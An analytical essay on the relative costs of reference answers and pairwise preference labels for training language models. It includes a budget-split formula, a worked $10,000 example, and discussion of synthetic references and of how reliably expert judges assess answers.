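Asking annotators for reasons can add very little time or a great deal. Marking the good and bad passages in two long answers took only 9% longer than choosing between them, which is about the increase Whitfill and Slocum found when annotators also stated a payment. Spoken explanations of chatbot judgements took roughly five times as long as the judgements themselves, and requiring written reasons for code preferences cut the pace from 90 pairs an hour to six. Careful reading probably takes most of the time when answers are long, so a few marks add little, whereas an explanation easily takes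 longer than a choice made in 40 seconds.

For reference answers, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates what an expert would charge to answer a benchmark question. A problem from MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics questions, takes about 12 minutes and costs $10. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, experts earned about $100 an hour, and skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes on each question. At that rate and pace, one answer would cost at least $50.

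*GDPval* is the most useful source because it covers writing and judging for the same professional tasks. Producing the work took an average of 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing a model's version cost $86, so a reference cost about four times as much as a judgement. The professionals estimated the writing times themselves, and their estimates may be too high. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, less than half of the 5 hours in the original paper. If writing takes half as long as the average estimate, a reference costs closer to twice as much as a judgement.

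A comparison often needs more than one judgement. GDPval had three experts grade each piece of work, which would cost $258 at the average price, not far below the $361 for a reference. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements for every pair in HelpSteer3-Preference. If a demonstration costs $2 and a judgement $1, three judgements of one pair cost more than a demonstration.

### Splitting $10,000

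Suppose a developer has $10,000, a comparison costs $1, and one judgement per pair is enough. A reference costs either $2, which is close to the cost ratio for synthetic data, or $20, which could be realistic for legal work. The lawyers' comparisons took under two minutes, so a document that takes 40 minutes to write would cost about twenty times as much as a comparison.

The advice to make a quarter of the examples demonstrations means something different at each price. If *f* is the share of examples that are references and ρ is the price of a reference divided by the price of a comparison, the share of the money that goes to references is

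$$s=\frac{\rho f}{\rho f+1-f}$$

For a quarter of the examples, this is 40% when references cost twice as much and 87% when they cost twenty times as much.

| Plan | References at $2 | References at $20 |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 5,000 references | 500 references |
| A quarter of the examples are references | 2,000 references, 6,000 comparisons | 435 references, 1,300 comparisons |
| A tenth of the examples are references | 909 references, 8,182 comparisons | 345 references, 3,100 comparisons |
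| A quarter of the money goes to references | 1,250 references, 7,500 comparisons | 125 references, 7,500 comparisons |

At $2, all three mixtures are reasonable. They contain 8,000 to 9,100 examples, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that a large share of preference data worked best at that size. Each mixture also has roughly the number of demonstrations that solved the cold-start problem.

At $20 per reference, keeping a fixed share of examples is a poor rule because references use up most of the money. It makes more sense to estimate how many references the model needs before comparisons become useful. If it only has to learn a format, 125 may be enough, leaving $7,500 for comparisons. This is an extrapolation, because neither paper tested a cost ratio above ten. Up to that ratio, Raghavendra and colleagues found that spending most of the money on preference data after some initial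 SFT generally worked well, and Wang, Verma and colleagues found that the exact split mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive.

The answer changes if the references contain something the model rarely writes. Suppose it includes a required fact in 2% of its responses and also writes the candidates. Only about 4% of pairs will contain the fact, so the developer pays $25 in comparisons for each pair in which a label can reward it. A $20 reference contains the fact every time. With coverage *q*, the two cost the same when

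$$\frac{1}{1-(1-q)^2}=\rho$$

This gives a break-even coverage of about 2.5% when a reference costs twenty times as much as a comparison, and 29% when it costs twice as much. Below these levels, writing a reference is the cheaper way to get the fact into the training data. The calculation leaves out how much the model learns from each example, but it shows why the price of a label can be a poor guide to the cost of adding a particular fact.

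### When references cost less than comparisons

References cost much less if a stronger model can write them. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3, or $0.0007 each. A developer could buy about 1,000 of these references for the $0.67 that one human comparison cost in the older figures. Even the synthetic preference labels from GPT-4o cost more than these references.

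Comparisons are then no longer cheaper than references, so they are worth buying only for what they add. In that experiment, comparisons did improve the models after SFT on the references, but the models made all 600,000 judgements themselves, so nobody had to pay annotators. At these prices, the cost of computation is no longer negligible. Wang, Verma and colleagues estimate that DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.0003 per example, nearly half the price of a DeepSeek reference.

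Models can also label data cheaply, though the price depends heavily on the model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, GPT-5.2 classified 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each, compared with $0.083 for a human label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the £0.41 that three crowdworkers' labels cost. These were classification tasks, so comparisons of long answers would cost more.

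Cheap data can still contain errors. As a rule of thumb, according to the chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, human preference data has high noise and low bias, and synthetic data has the reverse. Buying more labels averages out noise, but 60,000 references from one model will repeat whatever that model consistently gets wrong.

A developer could therefore spend the money saved on writing references on checking them. If a lawyer takes as long to check a reference as to make a comparison, each check costs about $4 at the lower hourly rate. Checking all 60,000 would cost $240,000, or 6,000 times the price of generating them. A developer with $10,000 could generate the full set and check about 2,500, preferably those where a mistake would do the most harm. This would be worthwhile if the references had errors as often as GPT-4's did on MT-Bench.

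Cheap references also require a model that is better than the one being trained and available for this use. The developer of the strongest model has no better one to copy. Others may face legal limits. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data labelled by its models.

### When nobody can write the answer

Sometimes the right expert exists but is too expensive. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) collected freelance projects that took professionals an average of 28.9 hours, and some cost more than $10,000. A single reference answer at that price would use up the whole budget in the example above.

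In other cases, the available experts no longer write better answers than the model. In GDPval's 2025 tests, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as at least as good as the professional's. Training the model to imitate the professional on those tasks would improve it little and might make it worse. Comparisons can continue past that point because a stronger model's work can replace the human work as the baseline. The GDPval paper lists this lack of an "upper limit" among the benchmark's advantages.

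Comparisons still need someone who can tell which answer is better. A reader may recognise a good poem without being able to write one, and a computer can verify a proof that was hard to find. But a judge who doesn't know a fact often can't recognise the right answer, as tests of LLM judges on finance questions showed. If nobody knows the maximum dose of a new medicine, asking judges to choose between 4 g and 6 g won't reveal it.

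Developers sometimes avoid such questions. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would probably have left the paracetamol question unlabeled, even though the project recruited specialists for science and programming.

Most professional work falls between a poem and a factual question in how objectively it can be judged. To test how well lawyers judge such work, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. When lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining about 50 of these judgements per task produced rankings with an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match).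 When the lawyers instead scored each document against an expert's checklist, the correlation was only 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long.

The better documents were usually longer, which complicates this evidence that comparisons are a cheap way to use expertise that is hard to write down. The researchers had lawyers judge another 300 pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer, and estimated that about two-thirds of the original preference was associated with length. Length may be a real sign of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer covers more exceptions, but a busy reader can also see it in two minutes without checking the law.

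Pooling judgements reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If every lawyer leans towards the longer document, 50 of them will favour it more reliably than one would. These lawyers could also have done the work themselves, given time, so the experiment doesn't test how well people judge answers they couldn't have produced. When judges can't produce the answers themselves, a developer might do better to pay for ways of checking parts of an answer, such as its sources or calculations, than for more opinions about the whole.
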